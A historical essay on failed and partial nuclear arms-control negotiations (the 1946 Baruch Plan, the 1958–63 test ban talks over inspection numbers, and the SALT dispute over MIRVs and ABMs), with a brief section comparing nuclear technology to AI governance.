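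The survey was also dangerous to the Soviet Union because a list of Soviet mines and plants would have given the United States the information it needed to attack them. American war planners had great difficulty choosing Soviet targets because they lacked intelligence, and several senior American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

American officials had similar grounds for suspicion. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says they would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because they were demobilising their army while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Gromyko's timetable would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, and detecting a secret Soviet programme would have depended on a committee that the Soviet Union could block.

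Each government was right about the effect of the other's plan but could learn little from it about the other's motives. Under Baruch's sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to hold back during the transition while the United States remained armed. Gromyko's sequence could have put the United States in the same position. Two governments could have written these plans whether they both preferred mutual restraint or both meant to cheat. They might have learned more from a gesture that involved a sacrifice, such as a halt to American bomb production during the talks, but both countries continued their programmes throughout.

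Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered far less. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse whatever the voting rules said, and the other signatories could then choose whether to go to war. Even Baruch's own team had doubts about the punishments. After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April, Baruch's colleague John Hancock wrote that it would take a great deal to make Americans launch an atomic attack over another country's violation, and called this the crux of the issue. At the State Department, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson that it was unwise to raise enforcement at all at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that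 Baruch had by then oversold the point to the American public and left himself little room to give it up.

### What Moscow was saying to itself

In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York and made some conciliatory remarks, and American officials expected him to be mild about the Baruch Plan. On October 29 he attacked it in the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and called Baruch conceited.

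Some of Molotov's cables to Stalin from those weeks are now public, and the historian David Holloway analysed them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). On October 12 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and the secret police chief, Beria, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. On November 7 Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspection of cuts in ordinary arms should be separate because it would be temporary, while atomic inspection would be permanent.

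Stalin's reply was probably a smaller concession than it appears when read alone, even though it addressed inspection, the issue that was supposed to divide the two sides. Skobeltsyn and Molotov both presented inspection as a way to repair a weak debating position. As Holloway describes them, neither Skobeltsyn's letter nor Molotov's cable covers where inspectors could go or what they could see. The inspection bodies would also have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and in the meantime he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from having it first.

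American signals were also hard to read. In November the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to see Stalin about atomic control and said that Truman attached great importance to it, according to a cable by the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year. If they are right, the ambassador was conveying a preference Truman no longer held, and Stalin had no way to check.

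At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again demanded an early ban that day, and the majority again answered that a ban should be part of a wider treaty on control. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

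The talks lasted almost three more years with little movement. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. According to the United Nations record, the Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, accused the United States of wrecking the Assembly's resolutions on atomic disarmament. A Soviet draft directive from that November rejected production quotas unless a ban came with them. The Assembly then asked the six powers most involved to find out whether there was any basis for agreement. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, five of them published a statement of the two opposing views. One supporter of the majority plan later complained, in a speech in the United Nations record, that the Soviet Union kept reintroducing its 1946 proposals.

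There is little evidence for the Soviet side of this story. Of the eleven documents Holloway was discussing, ten date from the last three months of 1946 and one from 1948, all later than June 1946, when the Soviet government was choosing its reply to Baruch. Historians had even less before the archives began to open in the late 1980s. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalled working from official statements, opaque military literature and information supplied by the American government. Western accounts of what the Soviet Union wanted therefore depended partly on what the American government had believed at the time.

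### How long the monopoly would last

The largest errors in the American record were about the technology. Zaidi and Dafoe collected several estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, which can be compared with the date of its first test, August 1949.

| Who | When | Belief | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | About a year too early |
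| General Groves | From November 1945 | Usually twenty years | About 16 years too late |
| Military planners | 1946 | American monopoly probably until 1956 | About seven years too late |
| About 60 per cent of the American public | October 1947 | The Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity | At least two years too early, near enough |

Groves made the worst estimate of how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, although he had the best access to secret information. He erred partly because he held Soviet industry in contempt, comparing it to an oxcart beside an American automobile. But Soviet national output in 1946 was about fourteen times the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman. Groves also expected the Soviet Union to be short of uranium. He had been working to corner the world supply, and in December 1945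 he claimed that the Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97 per cent of production. He assumed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not extract enough from it.

This belief was hard to correct because the purchasing effort was secret. Groves gave officials his conclusion without telling them what it depended on, and Truman's confidence in a long monopoly came directly from Groves. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore, but the rules that kept each part of the Manhattan Project separate prevented them from making the case effectively. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was withholding intelligence even from them.

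The same belief lay behind the hopes for international control. Oppenheimer's committee wanted international ownership of the mines because its members thought good uranium was scarce. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s ore had proved more plentiful than expected, which made the idea unworkable. The supposed scarcity had therefore made an agreement look more practical and less urgent than it was. The committee also counted on "denaturing", adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists, and Groves, criticised this as soon as the plan became public, and it has never worked as hoped.

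American officials were also wrong about the size of the arsenal they would be giving up. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. For most of the negotiations, nobody setting American policy knew how many bombs the country had.

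Correcting officials' overconfidence about the American lead might have made them more anxious to avoid an arms race, but it might also have made an attack more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe list this overconfidence among the reasons that the United States did not strike first, and they think credible news of Soviet progress could have pushed opinion towards war.

### Who spoke for the United States

People in Washington who supported international control wanted quite different things. Oppenheimer and most of the atomic scientists sincerely wanted an agreement. They thought an arms race would be a catastrophe and were ready to give up the American monopoly to prevent one. Baruch was at best a cautious supporter. He and his advisers regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a compromise. Others valued the talks mainly as propaganda.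 Office politics also influenced people's motives a good deal. For example, James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, created the Acheson–Lilienthal committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy.

Opinion polls did not show a clear American preference on how to control the bomb. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. The next month, only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the powers to agree never to use atomic bombs.

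"The American preference" therefore has a definite meaning only at a particular moment, as the terms that the person then in charge would have accepted. In March 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal report leaked to the press, those terms seemed to be Oppenheimer's. By June they were Baruch's, because Truman had let him make policy as well as present it. Truman had chosen Baruch largely because conservatives and Congress found him acceptable, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. A Soviet official who had studied the March report carefully would have misunderstood the American position by June, although nobody had tried to deceive him.

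The sincere supporters' preferences also changed. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had given up on the Soviet Union, and he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

### Was there an agreement to miss?

By the summer of 1946, the Americans who set policy wanted either international control on Baruch's terms or a continued lead in atomic weapons. Stalin wanted a bomb, and no known document settles whether he would have preferred that neither country have one. Each side believed that the other was seeking an advantage and would not disarm first, and both were right. Their mistakes were mostly about the technology, along with some details of timing and tone, such as Molotov's speech. Secrecy explains many of these mistakes, and quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran made each government more willing to believe the worst of the other.

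Was there a deal that both powers would have preferred to what followed? Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without one or two of its causes. They point to the problem of sequence, weak support in Washington, Stalin's commitment to the bomb and opposition to foreign inspectors, and the collapse of trust. They could imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or if the two powers had been equal in both conventional and atomic strength.

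The causes may not have been entirely separate, since Zaidi and Dafoe themselves say they were interrelated. Governments that trusted each other, for example, would have had less trouble over sequence. Zaidi and Dafoe's most persuasive evidence is about Stalin. He ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, so neither the punishments nor the veto clause can have provoked it. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up creating his own bomb.

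Gromyko added, however, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A leader in an assurance game would build the bomb because he expected his rival to keep it. The crash programme is consistent with that motive, but equally with a determination to have the bomb whatever the Americans did. Historians mostly favour the second explanation, because Stalin does not seem to have feared either the bomb or an arms race. In any case, Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, which his son published in 2009.

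Oppenheimer made the best contemporary case that American diplomacy was at fault. In 1948 he accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure to reach agreement, but asked why the United States had done so badly on such an important matter. He criticised it for working through United Nations committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding its own secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before it rejected Baruch's version. This is weak evidence of a missed chance, because the earlier plan also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage and would have put an international authority in charge of Soviet mines.

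The case for a missed opportunity is stronger if it starts earlier, with Bohr. If Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb in 1944 and offered to negotiate, talks would have begun before Hiroshima, when there was no American arsenal to surrender and no Soviet crash programme to stop. Truman had another chance to speak plainly about the project at Potsdam in July 1945, but avoided it. Soviet spies had already reported on the Manhattan Project, so telling Stalin would have mattered as a gesture. But the evidence about Stalin's preferences is thinnest for this period, and Bohr had no specific terms to offer. By Larson's test, a missed opportunity in 1944 is possible but unproven. For 1946, nobody has produced documents showing that the two sides' minimum terms overlapped, and most of the evidence suggests that they did not. The two sides disagreed over inspection again in the test ban talks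 of 1958, after Stalin's death.

### Differences between nuclear technology and AI

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote this history with artificial intelligence in mind, but in 2021 they also listed reasons to be careful with the comparison. Several of the differences they listed would make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology. AI was already in use across the world economy, and entering the field cost less. Its accident risks are subtler and probably harder to manage because, unlike a bomb, it is a complex adaptive system. Nuclear tests and supply chains are comparatively easy to monitor. Expanding a nuclear arsenal also adds little strategic value once the arsenal can survive an attack and strike back, and they saw no obvious equivalent point for AI.

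The setting was also different. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, while governments might have to decide about a future technology before seeing any such demonstration. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI research was more open than the Manhattan Project, and that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union. These last judgements depend on relations between governments and on how much companies publish, so they can go out of date much faster than the technical ones.

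## The number of inspections in the nuclear test ban talks, 1958–1963

By 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had nuclear weapons, and their diplomats had turned from abolishing the bomb to limiting tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The fallout alarmed people around the world. A test ban avoided the dispute over sequence that had divided Baruch and Gromyko, because no country would have to give up its bombs first. The three governments stopped testing and opened talks in Geneva on October 31, 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed, but the talks continued. By the end of 1962 the negotiators were arguing mainly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site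 of a suspicious tremor. Soviet leaders said Americans had led them to believe that two or three visits would be enough, while American negotiators were asking for eight to ten.

### Telling a test from an earthquake

Instruments outside a country can usually detect an explosion in the air, under water or in space. But an underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock and causes a tremor much like a small earthquake's. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed in Geneva that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They also estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents could not be told apart from a five-kiloton test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* To settle doubtful cases, inspectors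 would have to visit the site.

The number of inspections needed depended on the instruments. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes calculations that Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation gave Congress in 1960. With 21 seismic posts in the Soviet Union and others only in the United States and Britain, about 53 Soviet tremors a year would remain unidentified. Inspecting 30 per cent of them would take 16 trips. Adding posts in the rest of the world would reduce that to eight, and adding just four more Soviet posts to the original network would reduce it to six. American delegates were using very different figures at the time.

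They later adopted a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had estimated that there were at most 60 such tremors a year, which implied 12 inspections a year. American scientists thought there were more, so the United States asked for up to 20 inspections. The figures then changed as follows.

| When | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
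| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | No figure until Moscow accepts the principle | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10, in private | None, or 2 to 3 in one American account |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The difference between these numbers affected how likely inspectors were to reach the site of a secret test. Suppose instruments recorded 60 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. With 12 inspections, they would have a 91 per cent chance of reaching the site of at least one test. The chance would be 74 per cent with seven inspections and 43 per cent with three. Inspectors could improve these odds by using satellites and agents to choose where to go. But they might reach the site of a test and still find nothing. American experts told Congress in March 1963 that a careful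 tester could probably leave no proof, and nobody had yet tried the inspection techniques in the field.

### "A small number"

The Americans were deliberately vague about the number of inspections. The new draft treaty that they and the British presented in August 1962 left the number open. The chief American negotiator, Dean (1963), explained in *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that there was no point in discussing numbers until the Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle. Until then he spoke of an "appropriate" number.

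On October 30, 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, Dean met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later gave an official account of the meeting in the State Department's *173. Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. According to Foster, Kuznetsov called inspection unnecessary and unacceptable, and Dean replied that the United States had a small number of inspections in mind but gave no figure.

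Dean remembered a more pointed exchange, in which Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections by invitation and Dean answered "emphatically no". If Foster's account was right instead, the word "small" went undefined for eight days.

Dean and Kuznetsov met again on November 7. Dean wrote that Kuznetsov reminded him of the word "small", so he decided to explain what he meant by it. He said that better instruments had made it possible to go below 12 inspections a year, but to a number closer to eight or ten than to two or three. He also argued that three inspections a year really amounted to one, since the Americans could never risk having none left. In Foster's account, the figure is also eight to ten, and a Soviet diplomat, Timerbaev, checked it afterwards with Dean's colleague Alexander Akalovsky and repeated it correctly.

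Other Americans were talking to Soviet contacts. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met a Soviet scientist named Fedorov, whom he knew from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. Wiesner, who wanted to restart the negotiations, told Fedorov he was confident that the United States could reduce its own demand if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier position of accepting a small number of inspections. Jacobson and Stein write that he did not mean to suggest three or four. But the earlier Soviet position had been three, and Soviet delegates later said Wiesner had told Fedorov that two or three would open the way to an agreement.

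Western diplomats had created the same ambiguity in public. They had said that a treaty required only that the Soviet Union accept obligatory inspection and return to its position from before November 1961. They meant the principle of inspection, but a Soviet official could reasonably have thought they also meant the old number of inspections.

### The black boxes

At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement recommending sealed, automatic seismic stations, which people soon called "black boxes". They wrote that an international commission would need very few inspections if there were enough of these stations. Some of the Americans at the conference said privately that the West would settle for very few.

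Each government believed that the idea of using black boxes had come from the other side. Khrushchev attributed it to British scientists and thought the United States had agreed to it. Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal. He told Khrushchev that none of the American signatories represented the government and that none was a seismologist. The confusion affected the bargaining. The Soviet Union considered its acceptance of three black boxes a concession to the West, while the Americans saw a Soviet scheme that needed improvement and asked for ten.

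The two sides also wanted the boxes for different purposes. The Soviet delegates saw them as a way to check that each country's own seismic stations were reporting honestly, and three seemed plenty for that. The Americans hoped the boxes would help them identify more earthquakes, so they wanted them where most earthquakes happened.

### The letters

On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He said Dean had told Kuznetsov on October 30 that two to four would be enough. He also said he understood that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without some inspections, and that he was making the offer to remove this obstacle. To guard against spying, he wanted inspectors to travel in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and without cameras.

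The offer exhilarated Kennedy, though errors in the letter puzzled his advisers, who attributed them to hasty drafting. On December 28 Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding" and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections. He described this as a substantial reduction from the earlier range of 12 to 20, and had hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its own figure of two or three in return.

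So each leader thought he had just made a large concession and that the other should respond. Khrushchev had gone from accepting no inspections to accepting three, while Kennedy saw the Soviet Union returning to a number it had withdrawn a year before. Khrushchev answered on January 7 that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had accepted it only for the sake of agreement. He made concessions on the locations of inspections and black boxes, but not on the number of inspections.

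Talks began in Washington a week later. Foster wanted to settle how inspections would work before discussing how many there should be, but the Soviet delegates insisted on settling the number first. The State Department's *163. Memorandum of Conversation, January 22* records that Foster called the eventual number "x" and asked what it would be worth if inspectors could not do their work. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, replied that his side had no "x". He said that two or three inspections was a basis for agreement, not for bargaining, and that he suspected Foster was raising technical questions to push the number up. The Soviet side ended the private talks on January 31.

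In February Foster reduced the demand to seven inspections and proposed detailed rules for them. The other side would have 60 days after a tremor to request an inspection, and the team would normally have six weeks to search an area of no more than 500 square kilometres. The host country would fly the inspectors in, choose the route and send observers with them. Soviet delegates refused to comment on any of this until the West accepted their number.

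### How Moscow came to feel "hoodwinked"

The American government learned how Soviet leaders saw these events partly from Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*. Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to arrange meetings between private citizens of the two countries, because diplomats feared that any conciliatory remark would look like weakness. Cousins recalled in an interview that he went to Moscow in December 1962 to ask, on the Pope's behalf, for the release of a Ukrainian archbishop. Khrushchev told him there to talk again to Zhukov, a Soviet contact he had met two days earlier.

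Cousins described the conversation to Secretary of State Rusk, whose notes are in the State Department's *295. Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov said that Khrushchev had been convinced that three inspections and three automatic stations would fully satisfy the United States. He claimed that Wiesner had told him personally that two or three would be enough. He also said that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" by Kennedy's refusal and that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreement with the West. Rusk's notes seem to place these remarks during the December visit, but Kennedy did not refuse the offer until December 28. Either Zhukov said some of this later or the notes combine more than one conversation.

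Khrushchev told Cousins in 1963 that he had taken the reports of American views to the Council of Ministers and persuaded it to offer three inspections by arguing that this would secure a treaty. After Kennedy refused, Khrushchev felt he could not go back and ask the Council to offer more. His critics at home and in China would have said that the West would respond to any new concession by raising its demands again.

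Khrushchev's claim about Dean seems most likely to have come from a real misunderstanding, which Soviet delegates later exaggerated, but it is hard to be sure without the cables that the Soviet mission in New York sent home. He may have known the claim was false, since the correct figure had reached the mission by November 7, six weeks before he wrote to Kennedy, and a false claim would have been a useful way to put pressure on the Americans. But American officials never denied the Soviet account of Wiesner's talk with Fedorov, and some conceded that the Soviet Union might have honestly misunderstood the private conversations. Khrushchev's refusal to move afterwards is also consistent with his story.

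Soviet officials may have heard "eight to ten" accurately but not believed it. Negotiators can easily overstate their minimums, and several well-placed Americans had hinted at a lower number. The officials may also have assumed that a president's adviser, or scientists who signed a joint statement, would not speak so freely without permission. They were partly right to discount the American figure. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. But the officials were wrong to think that he would go down to three.

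### What each side wanted from inspection

The two governments also misunderstood each other's reasons. Kennedy wanted to end all testing, largely because he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he wanted enough inspections to make cheating risky. Khrushchev thought inspection served no technical purpose and that Kennedy needed it mainly to satisfy the Senate. If so, a token number would be enough, and it made little sense to argue over three or eight. Kennedy told him that inspection was essential to a reliable agreement, but Soviet delegates continued to describe their offer as a favour to help the Americans with domestic difficulties.

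Kennedy knew that inspection troubled Khrushchev but was "not sure that I fully understand why this should be so". He promised not to let inspectors collect other information about the Soviet Union, but this did not fully address the problem. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was, and an honest inspector could have learned that without trying to spy. The fear of espionage also had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of opening Soviet society to outside observers.

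### Would a number have been enough?

By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, though it might have accepted five. This small gap does not by itself show that the two sides were close to a complete test ban. The eight non-aligned countries at Geneva expected the United States to ask for five, and some of them drafted compromises, but both great powers discouraged them from presenting these.

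Still, five inspections would have been of little use without rules on where inspectors could go and what they could do there. The Soviet delegates said these details would be easy to settle once the West accepted their number. They may have meant it, but they never showed how. Goodby, who wrote *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, was one of the officials who worked on the American proposals. In an interview published by the diplomatic history archive ADST, he recalled that generous rules might have let the administration persuade Congress to accept a lower number, perhaps five. He and most of his colleagues doubted that they could get down to three.

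The Senate might have rejected even the American terms. A treaty needed 67 votes if every senator voted. In May 1963, after his staff made private enquiries, Senator Joseph Clark concluded that at most 57 senators would support the administration's proposal for a complete ban with seven inspections. A treaty with three would presumably have had fewer supporters. Some senators doubted that any inspection would find evidence of a test. Others had heard scientists testify that the proposed seismic system would generally miss explosions below one kiloton in granite and below 20 kilotons in loose soil, and that a tester could muffle larger ones in a cavern.

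Probably no number of inspections would have satisfied the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In April 1963 they stated that a treaty would be against the national interest unless it let the United States keep testing below the level instruments could detect. They also thought that superiority in nuclear weapons depended on an energetic test programme. Their opposition in Senate hearings would probably have defeated the treaty. Kennedy might have won some of them over, as he later did with the limited treaty, but they supported that treaty on conditions that included continued testing, which a complete ban would have ruled out.

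Kennedy's letter of December 28 had corrected Khrushchev's mistake about the number of inspections, but the Soviet position did not change. This is weaker evidence than usual that a conflict of interest was the real obstacle, because Khrushchev had already lost some political standing over the mistake, and the correction did not restore it. But if he had understood the American position all along, he might never have asked his ministers to agree to any inspections, so the misunderstanding may have produced the Soviet offer as well as the resentment that followed.

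The two governments could therefore have agreed on a number, but a complete ban that both could have put into force was unlikely. No document shows that Khrushchev would have accepted more than three inspections, and Kennedy probably could not have got a treaty with even seven through the Senate.

### The limited treaty

Both sides could accept another agreement, a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space. It would stop most of the fallout, and because it left out underground tests, each government could monitor it with its own instruments, without inspectors. The Americans had suggested versions of it in 1959 and 1961, and in August 1962 they and the British presented a full draft alongside their treaty for a complete ban. The Soviet Union rejected both. Goodby explains that the Soviets thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing.

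Over the next year the Soviet government changed its mind, though probably not because anyone had cleared up a misunderstanding. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become an open split, which gave him less reason to avoid an agreement with the West. The United States and the Soviet Union had also finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and had less to learn from further tests.

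The two sides also began to communicate differently. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to send senior envoys to Moscow who could speak for them directly. On June 10 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Goodby thought this helped reassure Khrushchev, who felt "burned" over the three inspections and now had a commitment from someone who clearly spoke for the American government. This is one participant's interpretation, but a public promise from the president was harder to misread than Wiesner's remarks to Fedorov.

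Khrushchev endorsed a limited ban in a speech in East Berlin on July 2. Two weeks later, the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, arrived in Moscow. The three governments initialled a treaty on July 25, with few changes to the 1962 draft, and signed it on August 5. The Joint Chiefs had opposed even this treaty in July as individual service heads, but they supported it once Kennedy accepted their conditions, and the Senate approved it. France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere, while the United States and the Soviet Union routinely tested underground.

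## Multiple warheads and missile defence in the SALT talks, 1969–1972

The treaty of 1963 limited where countries could test nuclear weapons but not how many they could have. Over the next few years the Soviet Union built up almost as many long-range missiles as the United States had, and in November 1969 the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They had to decide what to do about two new technologies. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads that a single missile carries and releases towards separate targets. An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads. In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited ABMs. They put no limit on MIRVs, and both countries went on to fit them to their missiles.

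### How each weapon created a need for the other

Suppose Norland has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and Estmark builds 100 interceptors that never miss. None of Norland's warheads would get through. If Norland then puts three warheads on each of the same 100 missiles, 200 warheads would get through, and Estmark would need 200 more interceptors to stop them.

MIRVs are also good at destroying missiles in their silos. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains little by firing first. With three accurate warheads apiece, 34 missiles could threaten 100 silos. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. ABMs could protect the silos, so a government that feared its rival's MIRVs had a reason to build ABMs. The rival then had a reason to build more MIRVs.

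*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes a sequence much like this one. The Soviet Union started building an ABM system around Moscow in the mid-1960s, American officials justified MIRVs as a way to penetrate it, and in March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, an ABM system meant at first to protect American missile fields. But President Johnson had approved the MIRV programme in January 1965, more than a year before the Moscow system became urgent in Washington. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads, so the United States might have built them anyway.

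In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, Spiers (1970) argued that the United States could safely give up MIRVs only if Soviet missile defences stayed small, but that it should want low ABM levels whether or not MIRVs were banned. He also warned that the American lead would not last. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, could carry seven times the payload of the American Minuteman, and so many more warheads. He estimated that without limits the Soviet Union could have 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, including 3,300 able to destroy hardened targets such as silos.

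Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo was carrying. A MIRV ban without inspectors therefore had to stop flight tests before either side had run enough of them to trust the weapon. The United States began its tests in August 1968 and finished them in the summer of 1970. The Soviet Union had tested missiles that released several warheads without aiming them separately, but it did not begin testing MIRVs until 1973.

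### Two halves of a ban

Both governments proposed a MIRV ban in Vienna in April 1970.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American proposal would have prevented the Soviet Union from ever testing a MIRV but allowed the United States to keep manufacturing one it had already tested. Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the American delegation, told the broadcaster WGBH that the United States could have legally built "thousands and thousands" of MIRVs as long as it kept them off its missiles. If the treaty had then collapsed, the United States could have fitted them to its missiles while Soviet engineers were still preparing their first test. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreign inspectors, which it had resisted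 since the Baruch Plan.

The Soviet proposal to ban the production and deployment of MIRVs would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing. The United States would then have had to rely on a Soviet promise that it had no good way of checking. It would also have had to stop its own programme just as the weapon was becoming ready for use.

The Nixon administration blamed the Soviet Union for the failure. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, the United States had tried to restrict testing and deployment, the "most verifiable activities", while the Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". The talking points therefore listed deployment as both verifiable and unverifiable. Spiers had written two years earlier that a ban on deployment alone would need highly intrusive inspection, and that the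 way to verify a ban was to monitor flight tests.

Together, the two proposals would have banned testing, production and deployment. Garthoff said the American delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to the American proposal, without removing anything from it, and Washington refused. After the Soviet Union renewed its proposal in Helsinki in November 1970, a committee of outside advisers recommended adding a ban on flight tests to it, according to a document from the National Security Archive. The committee noted that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection.

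Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later claimed that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a ban on MIRVs. Soviet delegates did not mention MIRVs at the first meetings in Helsinki in late 1969, but Kieninger found that Nixon had forbidden the American delegation to raise the subject or explore Soviet views on it. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, thought the Soviet side might have been waiting for the Americans to speak first, since Congress was pressing them to. Garthoff accepted that Kissinger sincerely believed Moscow was not ready for a ban, but added that "he wasn't sure enough to let us try".

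### Did either leadership want one?

In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line". Smith had proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs, no ABMs and no new missile launchers. Even two of Kissinger's aides came to favour the idea, and the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, agreed for a few months that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but Nixon would not let Smith present the proposal.

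Congress and the public still wanted a ban, and Kieninger argues that the White House designed its April 1970 proposal to satisfy them while making sure that the Soviet Union would refuse. In his account, Kissinger demanded inspectors to provoke a refusal and left production out of the proposed ban to make certain of it. If this is true, the White House misrepresented its preferences, and Soviet negotiators who took the proposal as a sign that Nixon did not want a ban were correct.

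The demand for inspections may also have come from the military's worries about cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had said since 1967 that they could not trust a ban without inspectors, although Kissinger's scientific advisers told him that American intelligence could monitor one without them. But those worries do not explain why Washington refused to add a ban on production, which would have restricted the Soviet Union more.

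Much less is known about what Soviet leaders wanted. Garthoff said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though the United States had already tested a MIRV and the Soviet Union had not. They thought the benefits would have justified the sacrifice. This testimony is second-hand, and Soviet leaders never had to make the decision. Spiers, who favoured a ban, expected that Moscow might refuse one that stopped it from catching up, and the Soviet proposal, which allowed testing, suggests he was right. In 1964, Soviet leaders had also turned down an American offer of a freeze that would have left them permanently behind. Kieninger, who worked mainly from American records, concludes that nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan.

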